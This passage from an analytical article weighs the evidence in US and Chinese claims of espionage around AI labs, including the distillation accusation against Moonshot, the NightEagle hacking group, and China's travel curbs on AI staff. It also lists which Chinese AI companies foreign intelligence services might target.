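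It works better for facts that officials can act on themselves, such as whether a lab has obtained banned chips. Even so, a lab that lost its chips because of such intelligence would be a weaker competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic.

In April 2026, the White House promised to share intelligence about distillation with American AI companies. A warning that someone is copying Claude protects Anthropic from theft, but Anthropic could also learn from the details how a rival trains its models.

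### What Washington says it knows about Moonshot

Some American statements suggest that the US government collects information on Chinese labs. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 and wrote, "We have information", according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand. AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that he also claimed the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models.

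Kratsios did not say where the information came from. Anthropic's records could show which requests reached Claude, but probably not what hardware Moonshot had in Thailand. The information about the hardware could have come from intercepted messages, but also from a server supplier or someone who worked at the data centre. His statement is therefore weak evidence of American espionage against Moonshot.

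The information may also be wrong. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the White House's account (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because Moonshot launched K3 so soon after Anthropic released Fable (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

### Chinese claims of American hacking

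The most detailed Chinese claim involving AI concerns a hacking group called NightEagle. In July 2025 the Chinese security company QiAnXin told a conference in Malaysia that the group had been spying on Chinese government, defence and technology organisations since 2023. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the group entered their Microsoft Exchange email servers through flaws unknown to Microsoft. Cyber Security News lists AI developers and chipmakers among the targets.

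QiAnXin placed the group in North America largely because it worked from 9 pm to 6 am Beijing time. The company thought these hours pointed to a time zone eight hours behind Greenwich, which is the American west coast in winter, but the working day there would be 5 am to 2 pm. The hours fit the east coast better, where they would be 8 am to 5 pm in winter. The NSA has its headquarters on the east coast, but Toronto, Bogotá and Lima are on the same time in winter. Hackers anywhere might also choose to work while their victims' security staff are asleep.

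Outsiders would find the claim hard to check. Risky Bulletin notes that QiAnXin did not explain how the group first gets into a network, and that the group uses different servers for each victim, so investigators cannot easily link one break-in to another. QiAnXin also may not be neutral, since DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* describes it as one of several contractors aligned with the Chinese state. But QiAnXin did publish a technical report, so other researchers have something to test.

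In August 2026 the Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, quoted an unnamed expert who said NightEagle operates from the United States. This claim is narrower than earlier descriptions of the group, and *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) gives no new evidence for it. The expert also said that the group was particularly interested in AI for China's aerospace sector and had begun attacking industries that use large models. Those victims may be customers of the AI labs rather than the labs themselves.

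In another case, China's Ministry of State Security said in October 2025 that it had "solid evidence" that the NSA had infiltrated the National Time Service Center, a research body that keeps China's standard time. Chinese officials say the aim was to prepare for sabotage, so the claim, even if true, is weak evidence of interest in AI. China's foreign ministry complains that Washington has never responded, but governments rarely comment on their own hacking, so the lack of a response doesn't confirm the accusation.

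The security ministry has also issued general warnings. In a May 2026 notice, it said foreign spy agencies were using "every possible means" to get core technologies and sensitive data from industries including chips and AI, with methods such as phishing, recruiting insiders and buying data on the dark web. According to Global Times' *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI*, the ministry also criticized Chinese staff for handling secrets carelessly. It did not describe a case at an AI company, so the notice is evidence that the ministry is worried, but not that a theft took place.

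In an article that September, the ministry's head, Chen Yixin, was more concerned about AI as a tool for spies. He wrote that foreign agencies used it to collect trade secrets and personal information, according to The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*. He named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers because of their hacking abilities, but did not accuse anyone of using either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

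### Travel limits on AI staff

In March 2025, China's government reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States because it feared data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*.

By May 2026, some people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources (carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned firms, but seldom by staff at private ones. Officials reportedly chose people by their importance to the country, so a junior researcher with rare knowledge could be restricted while a more senior manager was not.

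New national rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security". These rules are public, unlike the reported list of AI staff. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will only learn from actual cases how broadly China applies them (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

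Later that month, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel abroad, even for short trips. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) reports that the stated purpose was to prevent leaks through relatives. An executive whose family has to stay in China is also less likely to emigrate.

The travel limits could make espionage harder, because a foreign intelligence officer can approach an engineer much more safely at a conference in Singapore than in Hangzhou, where China's security services may be watching. But they don't protect against hacking. China also has an equally strong reason to stop its best engineers from taking jobs abroad, so the limits don't prove that foreign spies have been recruiting AI staff. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that American technology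 companies were offering salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars (*China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*).

The case of Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore, supports this explanation. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, and Beijing demanded that Meta undo the deal. Chinese authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country during the investigation. They were worried about an open purchase, not espionage. Strict limits may also backfire, because an ambitious engineer who expects to be put on the list has a reason to leave early.

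### Which Chinese companies the criteria pick out

American intelligence agencies think the United States leads in AI, so it has little reason to steal Chinese models to close a technology gap. It may want particular methods, such as ways to train a strong model on fewer chips. Several Chinese companies are potential targets under the other criteria.

| Company | What a foreign service might want | Main criteria |
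|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Customer records, cloud customers' data, plans for its Qwen models and its own AI chips | Bulk personal data, onward access, government and military work |
| Huawei | Access to networks abroad, output of its AI chips | Onward access, government and military work |
| DeepSeek | Chat records, work for the armed forces | Government and military work, onward access |
| Moonshot AI | Unreleased models, sources of computing power | Technology strength |
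| SMIC and CXMT | How many chips they can make, and with whose equipment | Government and military work, in part |

Alibaba meets the most criteria. The Pentagon has added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese "military companies", according to Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026). The listing doesn't prove that Alibaba works for the Chinese army, but it shows that American officials want to know whether it does.

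The chipmakers meet the criteria less fully. American firms can already get better chips from TSMC, so they have little use for SMIC's production methods. But American officials need to know how many AI chips China can make to judge whether export controls are working. The usability of this information is high because a government can act on it by changing its export rules, even without a factory or an AI industry of its own.

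Publishing a model's weights reduces the value of stealing them. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish its full weights on 27 July. A spy who stole the weights on the day of the announcement would have had them ten days early if Moonshot kept to that date. States with weaker AI industries than America's, such as Russia, would also gain little from stealing a model they could soon download.

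But the weights don't show what a lab will build next, which chips it trained the model on, whether it bought those chips legally, or what Chinese officials have asked it to do. A foreign service would have to look for that in the lab's email and contracts, or recruit someone who knows. It might also want unpublished versions of the model that the lab has adapted for the armed forces.

Chinese labs' chat records may be the closest parallel to Huawei's routers. If officials in a country the NSA watches use DeepSeek's online chatbot, their questions go to the company's servers, where a spy inside DeepSeek could read them. Officials who run the downloaded model on their own machines avoid this risk.
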